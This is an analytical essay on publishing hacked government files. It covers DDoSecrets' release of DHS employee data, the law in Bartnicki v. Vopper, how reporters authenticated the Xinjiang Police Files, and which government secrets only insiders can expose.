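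The files of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship systems, are harder to classify. They came out in September 2025 and totalled more than 500 gigabytes, including source code, work logs and internal messages. They showed that Geedge had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar with equipment that blocks websites and monitors traffic, much like China's own Great Firewall. Fang Binxing, who helped design the Firewall, was the company's chief scientist.

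It is unclear who copied the files. An engineer at Geedge could have leaked them, or an outsider could have hacked into its network and taken them. A hack would be a public interest hack in Coleman's sense only if the hacker advertised it. Silence protects the source in either case, so we may not learn which it was for years. Assuming a hack would overstate the strength of the outside channels, and assuming a leak would understate it, so it seems best to count the Geedge files as neither.

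### Deciding who gets the files

Few hackers can host terabytes of data, check it and keep it online against a government's wishes, so many pass it to an intermediary. The most active is Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets), a non-profit group launched in December 2018. DDoSecrets says its library holds more than 430 datasets from over 50 countries. One of these, BlueLeaks, came from more than 200 American police and intelligence offices. After DDoSecrets published it, German authorities seized the group's search server at the FBI's request.

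The group receives material from hacktivists, leakers and private collectors, reviews it and decides whether publication is in the public interest. Its members don't hack, according to The Record. It keeps a "Wanted" list, but co-founder Emma Best told CJR that the list includes only material already taken in breaches, because soliciting a theft would cross an ethical and legal line. The group has turned down people who offered to pay for access. It is less strict about where data comes from. WIRED's *Anti-Secrecy Activists Publish a Trove of Ransomware Victims' Data* describes how the group republished about a terabyte of data that extortion gangs had dumped online.

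When files contain a lot of private information, DDoSecrets usually gives them only to journalists and researchers who ask, as it did with the TeleMessage data. The Intercept (2023) contrasts this with WikiLeaks, which published everything for anyone to download. The Democratic committee's emails on WikiLeaks included donors' Social Security numbers. Reporters can also withhold a document. Ojalá's *Feminists under army surveillance in Mexico* describes a presentation from the Guacamaya files about women the army was monitoring, some of them 16 years old, but the outlet didn't publish the file.

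In October 2026 DDoSecrets published in full data on more than 41,000 employees and contractors of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of ICE. The data came from a hacktivist group called the Department of Peace. In March the group had released records of 6,681 applicants for ICE contracts, according to TechRepublic's *Hacktivists Claim DHS Breach, Leak 6,600+ ICE Contractor Records* (2026). Unlike the March files, which mostly concerned companies, the October files named people. Satter and Vicens (2026) report in *Leak website releases data on tens of thousands of DHS employees* that the files included work emails, phone numbers and job titles, as well as email groups that showed who was assigned to surveillance or undercover work.

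The hackers told CyberScoop they were responding to the homeland security secretary's promise to step up ICE operations. Best described the search tool, Icepick, as a way to "replace anonymity with accountability". A researcher quoted in *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees* (Starks, 2026) expected the email addresses and phone numbers to help people write records requests that officials couldn't easily dismiss.

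ZeroFox, a DHS contractor, asked the Icelandic company FlokiNET to take down Icepick, a leaked archive of DHS employees, because the data was stolen and could be used to locate people. FlokiNET refused, arguing that officers aren't private individuals while they enforce a government programme (Starks, 2026, *Leaked DHS employee archive, Icepick, faces challenges to stay online*).

Neither argument settles the matter. ZeroFox's test would have suppressed the papers from the FBI office in Media, because they were stolen and named agents. FlokiNET's defence covers only some of the people listed. *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (Manríquez, 2026) cites an early count in which Customs and Border Protection and ICE account for about 31,300 of the 41,191 records. That leaves nearly 10,000 people in other parts of the department, such as the agency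 that processes citizenship applications, and the data also includes officials who left years ago. Belonging to an email group about a surveillance tool doesn't show that someone used it. DDoSecrets could have published the groups and job titles and kept most of the names for reporters. That would have shown how the department is organised, though it would have been less useful to someone trying to identify a masked officer.

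### The argument for publishing

The case for publishing hacked government files rests on four premises: that the public needs to know what is in them, that the publisher took no part in the theft, that a hacker's motive doesn't make a genuine document less true, and that the benefit of publishing outweighs the harm to people named in the files.

Public need can justify publishing particular documents, but rarely a whole archive. It easily justifies publishing the Ramos briefing. It might justify disclosing the president's heart condition, since voters have some claim to know whether a leader is fit to serve. Most of the other four million records in the Mexican archive surely don't meet a public need.

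Journalists and publishers can find it hard to stay out of the theft. In 2014 a reporter asked Coleman how to let hackers know which topic he was working on, hoping they would take an interest. She told him it was illegal to seek a hacker's help. A publisher who never speaks to a hacker may still encourage others to hack. Phineas Fisher wrote a manual to inspire imitators, and the hackers who exposed the spyware seller FlexiSpy in 2017 thanked him for it. Encouraging more hacks is a real drawback of publishing, but refusing to publish wouldn't remove it, because hackers can post files themselves.

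The premise about motive is true but incomplete. Iran's satellite pictures of damaged American bases were accurate although Iran wanted to embarrass the United States. But motive affects which documents come out, and when. The Russians released one party's emails in an election year and published nothing comparable from the other side. Franceschi-Bicchierai pointed out that WikiLeaks released the emails of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, in daily batches, which kept them in the news far longer than a single release would have. In 2024, hackers working for Iran offered documents from Donald Trump's campaign to *Politico*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and all three declined to publish them. They could reasonably have published anything important while reporting who had stolen it and why, but publishing it without disclosing the source would have been much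 harder to defend.

A complete archive is the best protection against a hacker choosing what the public sees, although outsiders can seldom be sure that nothing is missing. It is also the most dangerous thing to publish. Limn's *This Has Been an Unauthorized Cybernetic Announcement* describes the 2015 release of customer records from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, by hackers who complained that the company had cheated its customers. Within days, blackmailers wrote to people in the database, threatening to tell their families.

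Releasing police and army files is also dangerous because they can be wrong about the people in them. The briefing on Ramos included an unsupported claim that he belonged to a drug cartel. Belarus's interior ministry had a database called "Street Riots" with almost 39,000 people in it, according to DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime*. Publishing such a file in full would spread the government's accusations and worsen the invasion of privacy that made the file scandalous. Restricted release avoids most of this harm, but the public must then trust the few people who have seen the evidence.

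### What American law protects

The leading American case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). In 1993, during a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school district, an unknown person illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials, one of whom talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. Someone left the tape in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union, who gave it to the radio host Fred Vopper. Vopper broadcast it, and the officials sued. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the First Amendment protected the broadcast, because Vopper had played no part in the interception, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and its subject was a matter of public concern.

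The Court thought the ordinary way to deter illegal recording was to punish the person who did it. The dissenters replied that people who record illegally are hard to catch, so the law must also discourage others from spreading the recordings. Hacking has strengthened the dissenters' point. In 2021, a grand jury in Seattle indicted maia arson crimew, the Swiss hacker who built the search tool for the DHS data, over earlier intrusions, but Manríquez notes that Switzerland doesn't extradite its citizens without their consent. The hacker says she didn't obtain the DHS data herself.

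The ruling is narrower than journalists sometimes assume. Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, stressed that the call contained a threat of violence and that the speakers were limited public figures. The Court did not decide whether the same protection would cover the publication of trade secrets or purely private gossip. The ruling does not protect hackers or reporters who help them.

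In 2019 a federal judge in New York applied the rule to a state's hack-and-leak operation. The Democratic National Committee had sued Russia, WikiLeaks and members of the Trump campaign. The judge dismissed the claims against WikiLeaks because it hadn't taken part in the theft, and held that asking for documents somebody else had already stolen didn't count as taking part. DDoSecrets makes roughly the same distinction with its "Wanted" list.

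Prosecutors have tested the limits of the protection in *Bartnicki*. In 2012 they charged the writer Barrett Brown with trafficking in stolen data for sharing a link to the Stratfor files, which contained credit card numbers. They dropped those charges in 2014, though he went to prison for other offences. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. His main source, Chelsea Manning, was an insider. Because he pleaded guilty, no court decided whether the First Amendment protects someone who publishes classified files. An intermediary that releases a hacked archive of military secrets therefore can't be sure that *Bartnicki* would protect it.

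The First Amendment also restrains only the government, so it doesn't stop private companies from restricting access to a hacked archive. After FlokiNET refused to remove the DHS archive, the site's domain registrar suspended its address, and the archive was offline until the site moved to another registrar. The social network Bluesky blocked links to the archive because it shared people's contact details without their permission.

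## The Xinjiang Police Files and the authentication of hacked documents

An anonymous hacker can't vouch for stolen files the way a known insider can. In Mexico, R3D could compare a hacked army email with a copy it had obtained through an official request, and in Belarus former police officers helped the hackers check the data they had taken. Adrian Zenz, the German scholar who had collected Xinjiang's tender notices, had no such help when a stranger sent him tens of thousands of files from the region's police. He had to judge whether they were real by examining them and comparing them with whatever else he could find.

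### What the hacker sent

The files came from police computers in two Xinjiang counties, Konasheher and Tekes. Zenz (2022), in *The Xinjiang Police Files*, writes that the hacker contacted him unexpectedly and set no conditions, but asked to stay anonymous. The hacker had decrypted some of the files, and Zenz took no part in the hacking or decryption. Epp, Giesen and colleagues (2022), in the German magazine Der Spiegel's article *Datenleak gibt einzigartigen Einblick in Chinas brutalen Unterdrückungsapparat*, report that nobody paid for the material.

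Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist organisation in Washington, and China has imposed sanctions on him. He shared the files with 14 news organisations, which ran their own checks.

The spreadsheets from Konasheher covered about 286,000 people, nearly everyone in the county. Zenz's team wrote a program to search 454 spreadsheets for signs of detention, such as an arrest date, a prison sentence or the name of a camp. They found 184,803 adults from ethnic groups other than the Han, China's majority. The police had recorded at least two such signs for 22,762 of these adults, or 12.3%. Including people with only one sign raises the share to 12.7%.

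The estimate of over 12% includes people in ordinary prisons and detention centres as well as re-education camps, and the program made some errors in both directions. But the rate was more than 64 times China's national imprisonment rate, so ordinary crime can't explain much of it. Applying the figure to all of Xinjiang is riskier, because it comes from a single county that may not be representative of the region.

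The hacker also sent 5,074 photographs that police took of people in Konasheher between January and July 2018. The spreadsheets identified 4,989 of the people photographed and recorded at least two signs of detention for 2,884 of them. Their detention is "confirmed" only by agreement within the police's own records. A portrait alone wouldn't show that someone was detained, because the police were then collecting biometric data from much of the population. The youngest detainee, Rahile Omer, was 14 when police first detained her. She was flagged for a connection to an existing case by the surveillance platform whose app Human Rights Watch had analysed. Her father, a government official, was already in detention.

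Other files contained instructions for the camp guards. If a detainee tried to escape and ignored a warning, the police were to shoot the person dead.

### How much a match is worth

Authentication mostly consists of looking for matches between new material and something already known. Some matches are worth far more than others, and the likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the chance of finding the match if the document is genuine, divided by the chance of finding it if the document is a forgery:

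likelihood ratio = P(match if genuine) ÷ P(match if forged)

The updated odds that a document is genuine are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A sceptic who thinks there is a 20% chance that a document is genuine starts with odds of 1 to 4. The percentages below are invented, but they show how much the result depends on what a forger could have known.

| | Fact that anyone could look up | Fact that the forger couldn't know |
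|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if genuine | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of a match if forged | 90% | 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 90 |
| Chance that the document is genuine after one match | 21% | 96% |

Clerks make mistakes, so a genuine document's chance of matching is below 100% in both columns. A forger will usually get a published fact right, so finding that fact in the document barely changes the probability that it is genuine. Even ten such matches would raise the sceptic's 20% only to about 30%, far less than a single match with a hidden fact would. The 30% is likely too high, because it treats the ten matches as independent, and a forger who looked up one date probably looked up the rest.

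The ratio also depends on who the supposed forger is. An activist in Europe would be very unlikely to know a Konasheher policeman's mobile number, but the Chinese police have it on file.

### Identity numbers

Every Chinese citizen has an 18-digit identity number. The first six digits are a code for a place, the next eight give the date of birth, and the next three distinguish people born there on the same day. The last of those three is odd for men and even for women. The final digit of the number is a check digit. The police had put the person's number and the time in each photograph's filename.

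Zenz's team first tested whether the cache was internally consistent. They used a program to match the numbers in the filenames to the names in the spreadsheets and sort the portraits by the age and sex that each number implied, then checked whether the faces fit. A few plainly did not, such as young children with an older adult's number. Zenz considers such errors normal for government records from Xinjiang. The test would catch a careless forger, but anyone who could write a similar program could produce a consistent set of numbers.

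He then compared the numbers with four outside collections and found 209 matches. Of these, 195 were in the "Xinjiang QQ Files", about 25,000 local government documents that he had obtained in 2019. Nine were on government web pages, three were in a database that the facial recognition company SenseNets had left unsecured online, and two were in the Xinjiang Victims Database, a public register of people who have disappeared into the system.

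A rough calculation shows that luck can't explain the 195 matches. Each place and birth date has 1,000 possible ID numbers, so Konasheher has about 22 million across sixty years of birth dates. About 4% of the people in the photographs also appear in the QQ Files. If the same share of the whole county does, the QQ Files contain some 11,000 of its residents. A forger who made up 5,000 plausible ID numbers would expect two or three matches.

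So the numbers belong to real people, although a forger could have taken them from a genuine list of residents. Zenz argues that someone working from public material would have produced many more than the 14 matches he found with public sources. Most of the 209 matches depend on his own collection, which made them hard for a forger to anticipate but also makes them harder for others to check.

One of the two people in the Victims Database was Tunsagul Nurmemet. Her entry there and the police files both describe a homemaker whom police detained in August 2017, at house 103 in group 6 of a village in the same township, though they give the village different names. She was 21 and had been nursing a baby. A forger could have copied the matching details from the public entry, but that entry placed her in a re-education camp, whereas the police files recorded a 16-year sentence for "gathering a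 crowd to disrupt the social order" and another public order offence.

### Cameras and places

The portraits from Konasheher have no camera data, so Zenz compared the backgrounds of the images. He sorted them by place and time and played them in quick succession. Portraits that should have come from the same room showed the same marks on the wall, doors and iron bars. In a series of 40, the same woman stands guard in the same clothes, with a name tag from the county's "Vocational Skills Education and Training Centre", the official term for a camp.

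The photographs from the detention centre in Tekes have camera data. Those that Zenz reproduces all have the serial number of the same Canon camera. Image 3337 is dated 3 September 2017, image 4150 is dated 28 September 2017, image 7742 is from February 2018, and image 0196 is from August 2018. The numbers rise with the dates and start again after 9999, as a camera's counter would. Free software can change any of this data, so the consistency supports the photographs' authenticity but doesn't prove it.

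In one sequence of pictures, police enter a room and hood and shackle detainees. About four minutes later, one detainee is in a "tiger chair", a steel chair with restraints. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) says some of the Tekes pictures show an anti-escape drill. If so, they are better evidence of how the guards trained than of what happened to a particular prisoner.

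Der Spiegel's researchers located the Tekes centre by matching details in a photograph of armed police in its yard, including two grey doors, to Google Earth. The satellite image was public, but a photograph from inside the guarded yard was not, so a forger would have needed to take one there or make a convincing fake. Reporters in the consortium located three detention sites in all, according to *Secret police files put a face to China's repression in Xinjiang* (Gutiérrez and Blanco, 2022). Some of the photographs also contained GPS coordinates.

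The match between the written instructions for one Konasheher camp and its satellite image is weaker evidence that the documents are authentic. The documents divide the camp into four study areas and assign police to four floors in each, and the image shows four large buildings with four floors each. However, a forger could have found these details online before writing the documents.

### Speeches, phone calls and relatives

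The cache included transcripts of speeches by Chen Quanguo, who ran Xinjiang as Communist Party secretary from 2016 to 2021. In one from June 2018, Chen said that if anyone challenged the authorities as rioters had in 2009, the security forces should "first kill and then report". An official chronicle confirms the speech's date and title. Another transcript, from 28 May, gives no year but mentions the third day of Ramadan, which fits 2017. These matches are weak evidence that the transcripts are authentic, because a forger could have found the chronicle entry and the Ramadan date in a few minutes.

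BBC reporters called the numbers listed for more than 150 police officers and officials, and several answered and confirmed their names, jobs and offices, according to VOA's *Leaked Xinjiang Files Are Not Just ‘Lies and Rumors’*. That is a small share, but a forger would have found this check much harder to prepare for, because very few outsiders could have matched working numbers to the right names.

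Journalists also showed photographs to relatives abroad. Nurmemet's husband, Abdurahman Hasan, who had left Xinjiang in January 2017, recognised her. Epp and colleagues describe meeting him in the Netherlands, and Gutiérrez and Blanco mention a BBC interview with him in Istanbul. According to Der Spiegel, he learned of her sentence before he saw the picture, so he expected to see her. His recognition would have been stronger evidence if he had picked her out of a set of unnamed portraits. Even so, a forger would have needed an unpublished photograph that he would accept as one of his wife.

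Nursiman Abdureshid, a Uyghur woman in Turkey, also has relatives in the police records. In June 2020, two years before the files appeared, the Chinese embassy in Turkey confirmed to her that members of her family were serving sentences of more than ten years. An outside forger could have learned of the embassy's answer only through her.

Another apparent match is weak evidence of authenticity. A police order from July 2018 told officers in Ili, the prefecture that includes Tekes, to watch a group of visiting European diplomats. Der Spiegel obtained a confidential European Union report on a diplomats' trip to Xinjiang that summer, during which police stopped one of them on a morning jog. But that trip went to Korla, Kashgar and Hotan, none of which is in Ili.

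The news organisations also gave some documents and pictures to forensic specialists. Epp and colleagues concluded that the files were genuine. USA Today, another member of the group, said more cautiously that the consortium couldn't verify all the data and photographs but had found evidence to support Zenz's conclusions.

### The risk of planted forgeries

Zenz warns that someone who wanted to discredit research on Xinjiang might leak false documents, perhaps modelled on published ones. He thinks this cache is too large and too visual for anyone but the Chinese government to have produced. It contains thousands of portraits and scenes from police stations, training sessions and a county command centre. He made this argument in 2022, and AI image generators have since weakened it.

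The files also contain a lot of trivial detail. One disciplinary notice concerns Wang Ruilei, a 23-year-old policeman at a Konasheher camp who disliked the canteen food and ordered a Uyghur chicken dish to his watchtower. He switched off the surveillance system so that it wouldn't record the delivery. This set off an alert at the prefecture's command centre, and he spent three days in confinement. A forger would have little obvious reason to invent this, although a clever one might include such details to make the files look authentic.

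But if only the Chinese government could have produced the cache, Zenz's checks are least able to rule out forgery by the government itself. It has the identity numbers, the officers' phone numbers and the prisoners' photographs, so a document it planted would pass nearly every test that a real one would. Passing those tests would therefore do little to distinguish the two, with a likelihood ratio of about one. The government could also add a few false pages to a genuine archive, so five thousand real portraits don't show that a speech in another folder is authentic.

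The best reason to doubt such a plot is that the government would have had to expose the false document it planted, and it exposed none in its replies. The Foreign Ministry called the files "cobbled-together material" from "anti-China forces", according to DW's *China* (2022). Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the embassy in Washington, told reporters that Xinjiang enjoyed "social stability and harmony" and didn't answer their questions about the documents. If the record of Nurmemet's sentence was false, the government could have refuted it by letting her talk to her husband. But officials may refuse to discuss stolen files whether or not the files are genuine, so their silence about the contents is only modest evidence.

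Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, told DW there was "every reason" to believe the files were accurate, because they agreed with many testimonies his organisation had collected. This agreement supports what the files show about the camps, but it is weaker evidence that the files are genuine, because former detainees had already described much of this publicly and a forger could have followed their accounts.

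The UN human rights office made the most careful judgement in its August 2022 assessment of Xinjiang, which considered the Police Files together with four earlier releases (OHCHR, 2022). It found that a number of the documents were highly likely to be authentic and that it couldn't verify others, though nothing suggested that those were false. It cited the documents only where they agreed with other sources, and never relied on one alone for a finding. This is a sensible rule for material from an unknown source. But the main reason to want a hacked archive is to learn new facts, and under this rule a document that reveals something entirely new can't be used until other evidence confirms it.

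### What insiders supplied and what the hack added

Zenz's paper lists the internal and semi-public Xinjiang documents that researchers and reporters had published since 2019, with their sources.

| Release | First published | How it got out | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang Papers | November 2019, in full 2021 | Insider, through intermediaries | Secret speeches and orders from central and regional leaders |
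| China Cables | November 2019 | Insider, through an exile | Regional order on running the camps |
| Xinjiang QQ Files | November 2019 | Local social networks, without hacking | Township files, including lists of detainees |
| Karakax List | February 2020 | Insider, through the same exile | Reasons for detaining 311 people |
| Urumqi Police Database | January 2021 | Leak or hack, unclear which | About 250 million surveillance entries |
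| Nankai Report | March 2021 | Public, later withdrawn | Chinese academics' study of labour transfers |
| Xinjiang Police Files | May 2022 | Hack | County police files, photographs and speeches |

The insiders supplied few but well-chosen documents. The eleven documents published in full from the Xinjiang Papers showed how the country's leaders had shaped the policy, and included the regional leadership's order to "round up all who should be rounded up". The main document in the China Cables was a telegram signed by Zhu Hailun, then the region's second most powerful official. It required double-locked doors and measures to stop escapes during classes, meals and toilet breaks. The telegram was the first strong proof that officials secretly ran the "schools" as prisons.

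The hacked files showed how police in Konasheher county had turned such orders into detailed written instructions. These covered each of the situations in Zhu's telegram, down to haircuts and showers, and added when to shoot. The files also contained many more names and faces than the insiders' releases. Officials in Beijing would have had little use for thousands of county mug shots, so a leaker there might never have come across them.

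Leaked and hacked documents also help to authenticate each other. The cache contains a full, unredacted copy of a central government document that was already in the Xinjiang Papers, so a leaker and a hacker apparently obtained the same text separately. That would be strong evidence if the copies agreed in passages that no one had published, but much weaker if they agreed only in published ones.

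Public sources revealed a surprising amount about the camps. They included the tender notices and the Nankai Report, co-written by a former municipal official, which described the camps as a "drastic short-term measure". The report's publishers later took it down. In October 2019, the Xinjiang authorities also ordered local offices to move sensitive files to secure or offline systems and to remove evidence of people's "detention status". The QQ Files came from before that order, when file security was looser, and the Police Files contain nothing later than 2018.

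The comparison is also uncertain because only the hacker's account to Zenz indicates that an outsider took the files. Zenz's checks would have produced the same results if an employee had taken them.

### Zhao Kezhi's speech

Zenz considers a speech by Zhao Kezhi, China's minister of public security, the most important document in the cache. Zhao gave the speech in Urumqi, the regional capital, on 15 June 2018. The hacker's copy is a scan of a paper transcript marked classified.

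Researchers had long assumed that Xi Jinping approved the camps, but they had little direct evidence. The Xinjiang Papers quoted him on many parts of the crackdown, though never directly on mass internment in the camps. Zhao's remarks linked Xi to the detentions more directly. Zenz writes in ChinaFile that Zhao complained four times that Xinjiang held more detainees than it had room for. Zhao said that another party leader had reported the overcrowding after a visit in April 2017, and that Xi had then ordered the region to hire more staff, enlarge its detention facilities and invest more in them. Zhao also promised central government money for new detention centres in the south.

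Zenz also uses the speech to support his estimate that China interned between one and two million people, but it is much weaker evidence for this. Zhao said that two million people in Xinjiang had been influenced by separatist or pan-Turkic thinking, and that more than two million in the south had been influenced by religious extremism. The two groups may overlap, and he never said that the state had detained either. Complaints about crowding show that there were more prisoners than places, but they don't establish the number of either.

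The speech is also harder to authenticate than the portraits, as Zenz acknowledges. Official reports confirm the event, and a summary on a local government website repeats some of its key phrases, but a forger could have built a false transcript around that summary. Chen's speech three days later describes and echoes Zhao's, but it came from the same hacker. No known outside source confirms the most important passage, which concerns Xi's order. That passage is probably genuine, because it fits the construction that satellite images show in the second half of 2018 and because nobody has found a forgery elsewhere in the cache. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that Nurmemet went to prison.

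If the transcript is real, it is evidence that outsiders can obtain a government's high-level records. The hacker didn't have to break into the ministry in Beijing, because a copy was on a police computer in Konasheher. Leaders who want thousands of local officials to carry out a policy have to send them instructions, and every office that keeps those instructions is another place to steal them from. But those offices receive only what the leaders want them to know. Xi's order reached Konasheher second-hand, in a speech full of praise for him, and any record of what he and his colleagues said before he gave it was presumably never sent there.

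## Which kinds of government secret need an insider

Outsiders can establish some parts of an accusation much more easily than others. They may have to show that an act occurred, who did it, who ordered it, why, and what legal theory the officials relied on. Anyone who bought satellite images could watch China build its camps, but the most direct evidence that Xi Jinping ordered more of them is a second-hand remark in a speech by Zhao Kezhi.

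### Five things to prove

| What outsiders must show | Can traces show it? | Internal record that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| That an act occurred | Often | Log, casualty report, photograph |
| Who did it | Sometimes, if few people could have | Duty roster, passenger list, server log |
| Who ordered it | Rarely | Written order, minutes, messages |
| Why | Rarely, though they can rule out some motives | Planning memo, target file |
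| Under what legal theory | Almost never | Legal opinion, application to a court |

An act usually leaves traces outside the office where officials decided on it. After the Minab strike, traces showed what had happened and whose missile it was, but the explanation of why it happened came from officials. An order passes only between officials. A legal theory may leave no trace at all, because a wiretap works the same way whether or not a government lawyer has approved it.

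Traces can still narrow down the motive. An air force may bomb one school by mistake, but if it bombed ten clearly marked schools in a fortnight, a mistake would be hard to believe. Even then, the pattern wouldn't show whether a general ordered the bombing or only failed to stop it.

Internal records can be exposed without an insider. Hackers, courts, parliamentary committees and freedom of information requests have all produced them. But somebody has to look for the record, and people rarely look for something they have no reason to suspect.

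### Deep and shallow secrets

In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen calls a government secret shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can roughly guess what, and deep if a small group of similar officials conceals even the secret's existence. He took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who was writing about private dealings. For example, if a boss holds a closed meeting about an employee's work, what the boss says there is a shallow secret if the employee knows the meeting took place and a deep one if she doesn't.

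An employee who doesn't know about a meeting can't decide whether to ask about it, however clever or persistent she is. Outside investigators have the same problem, because they have to choose a piece of desert to examine, a phone number to buy or a word to search for. Unredacted (2010), a blog about government records, points out that it is hard to request information that you don't know exists. Carl Stern could ask the FBI about COINTELPRO only because he had seen the word on a routing slip.

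Most secrets lie between the two extremes. Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to a few intelligence officers. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers would barely increase the number of people who know, but it might change the outcome, because people whose job is to enforce the law might object.

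A secret's depth also depends on how specifically one describes it. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was developing weapons in secret, but hardly any could have guessed that it was conducting radiation experiments on people.

Pozen suggests that deep secrets may also be more likely to leak, because an official who objects has few people to complain to. His example is Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who phoned the *New York Times* about President George W. Bush's secret wiretapping programme. If Pozen is right, insiders are most likely to reveal the secrets that are hardest for outsiders to find. However, a single case is weak evidence, and nobody can count the deep secrets that never came out.

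### My Lai and Abu Ghraib

Past leaks give a rough test of how much outsiders could have found on their own. The answers are conjecture, and the famous cases are a biased sample because an insider came forward in each.

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai and nearby hamlets in South Vietnam. Local people knew about the killings from the start. According to The Nation's *The Untold Story of My Lai*, a South Vietnamese government field worker reported two days later that 427 civilians and guerrillas had died, and an American adviser read a translation of the report. The Viet Cong also broadcast an account. The army's later inquiry, partly reproduced on the website Famous Trials, records that the brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, referred to "reports and propaganda received from Vietnamese sources".

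So outsiders already knew about the massacre, but they couldn't get Americans to believe them. Persuading Americans took Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about the killings from men who were there. The Department of the Army (1974) printed his letter to the defence secretary, dated 29 March 1969, with its report. Ronald Haeberle, who had been at My Lai as an army photographer, published his pictures that November.

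Many soldiers had known for a year. According to the extracts on Famous Trials, the inquiry thought the men of the company responsible had kept quiet because so many were implicated and the operation seemed to have official approval. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson, who did complain at the time, belonged to a different unit. This fits Pozen's view that it matters what sorts of people know a secret, as well as how many.

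In 1968, open-source investigation and stolen records probably couldn't have proved the My Lai massacre. There were no commercial satellites, and few villagers can have owned a camera. A burglar who broke into the division's offices would have found an official claim of 128 enemy dead and only three captured weapons, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that soldiers massacred civilians.

Today outsiders could probably prove that the killings happened and identify the unit responsible. In March 2022, Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. Commercial satellite images showed bodies in a street while the Russians still held the town, which contradicted Moscow's claim that Ukraine had staged the scene after Russian troops left. The *New York Times* later identified a Russian paratroop regiment as the unit responsible, using videos and the records of calls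 that soldiers had made on their victims' phones.

It would still be difficult to show who was ultimately responsible for a massacre like My Lai. The Nation argues that the inquiry wrongly cleared General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam. His directive allowed "free-fire zones" in places long under Viet Cong control, and The Nation reads it as implying that civilians there had no protection. Even with the internal record, people disagree about what it authorised.

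At Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, American guards photographed themselves abusing Iraqi prisoners in late 2003. Released prisoners described abuse in American custody to the Associated Press that autumn, with little effect. In January 2004 Joseph Darby, a soldier in the guards' company, gave army investigators a disc of the photographs, and CBS broadcast some of them in April.

A satellite image of Abu Ghraib would have shown only a prison that everyone knew about. A hacker in 2003 could perhaps have taken the pictures from a guard's computer, but would have needed a reason to choose that guard. Today the pictures would probably be on phones and in online backups, where an outsider could more easily get them, as the Xinjiang police photographs suggest. But anyone can now generate a convincing picture of a hooded prisoner, so an outsider would have a harder time persuading people that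 the pictures were real than an insider like Darby, who could say where his disc had come from.

The photographs identified the guards but not who had set the interrogation rules. The public learned more about that in June 2004, when someone leaked a 2002 Justice Department memo that defined torture very narrowly, and the Pentagon released internal papers in which Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved harsh methods for Guantánamo Bay.

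### The Pentagon Papers

The documents Daniel Ellsberg leaked were mostly about the government's motives. They also revealed some hidden operations, including bombing in Laos and raids on the North Vietnamese coast, but the people under attack already knew about these. A journalist with today's satellite images could probably show that someone was bombing Laos, and perhaps identify the air force from its bases and bomb fragments.

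No satellite could have shown that officials were planning to bomb North Vietnam in 1964 while President Johnson campaigned as the candidate who wanted no wider war. A satellite also could not have revealed the March 1965 memo in which John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, gave 70% of the weight among America's war aims to avoiding a humiliating defeat and 10% to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese.

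A hacker could steal such a memo today if it were on a system they could reach. But Ellsberg also had the advantage that he and dozens of other analysts had compiled the evidence from government files into a 47-volume history, the Pentagon Papers. A hacker who stole the original files would have the same evidence scattered among a vast number of routine cables, and might not notice that a planning paper contradicted a campaign speech.

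### The secret reading of the Patriot Act

The National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting the phone records of most Americans in late 2001, including the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what anyone said. The president alone authorised this until May 2006, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, then approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation, and the government argued that practically everyone's phone records were relevant.

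*USA Today* reported the collection itself that same month, using unnamed sources. The legal theory stayed secret for seven more years, although the text of the law was public. Senator Ron Wyden knew the theory from his work on the intelligence committee but couldn't say what it was. In May 2011 he warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn of it, according to *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011).

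His hints were enough for outsiders to start guessing. In *Patriot Act Extension* (White, 2011), Kevin Bankston of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noticed that Wyden's ally Mark Udall seemed more worried by fewer than 100 uses of Section 215 than by about 25,000 FBI demands of another kind. He inferred that each use might cover an enormous number of people, and correctly guessed at "bulk collection" of phone records. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a think tank, made a bolder guess that the government might also be tracking people's locations in real time, which goes well beyond the programme the Board described.

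Another correct guess may have been based on the wrong evidence. *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says* (Ackerman, 2011) reported that requests under Section 215 had jumped from 21 in 2009 to 96 in 2010, and that the American Civil Liberties Union had concluded that some kind of bulk collection was under way. But the phone programme was already four years old, and the court renewed it only about every ninety days. It would have accounted for just a few requests a year, so something else probably caused the jump.

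Bankston himself said that outsiders who talked in specifics were "speculating without any knowledge". The outside channels could have done little to help him. The phone companies handed over the records, so there was nothing to photograph and no spyware on anybody's phone. A hacker might have stolen the court order to Verizon that Edward Snowden leaked in June 2013, but it didn't explain the court's reasoning. According to the Board, the court first explained why it allowed the programme in an opinion issued on 29 August 2013, twelve weeks after the leak. A hacker who copied all the court's files in 2012 could have pieced together only part of the legal theory, from the government's application and a 2004 ruling on internet records.

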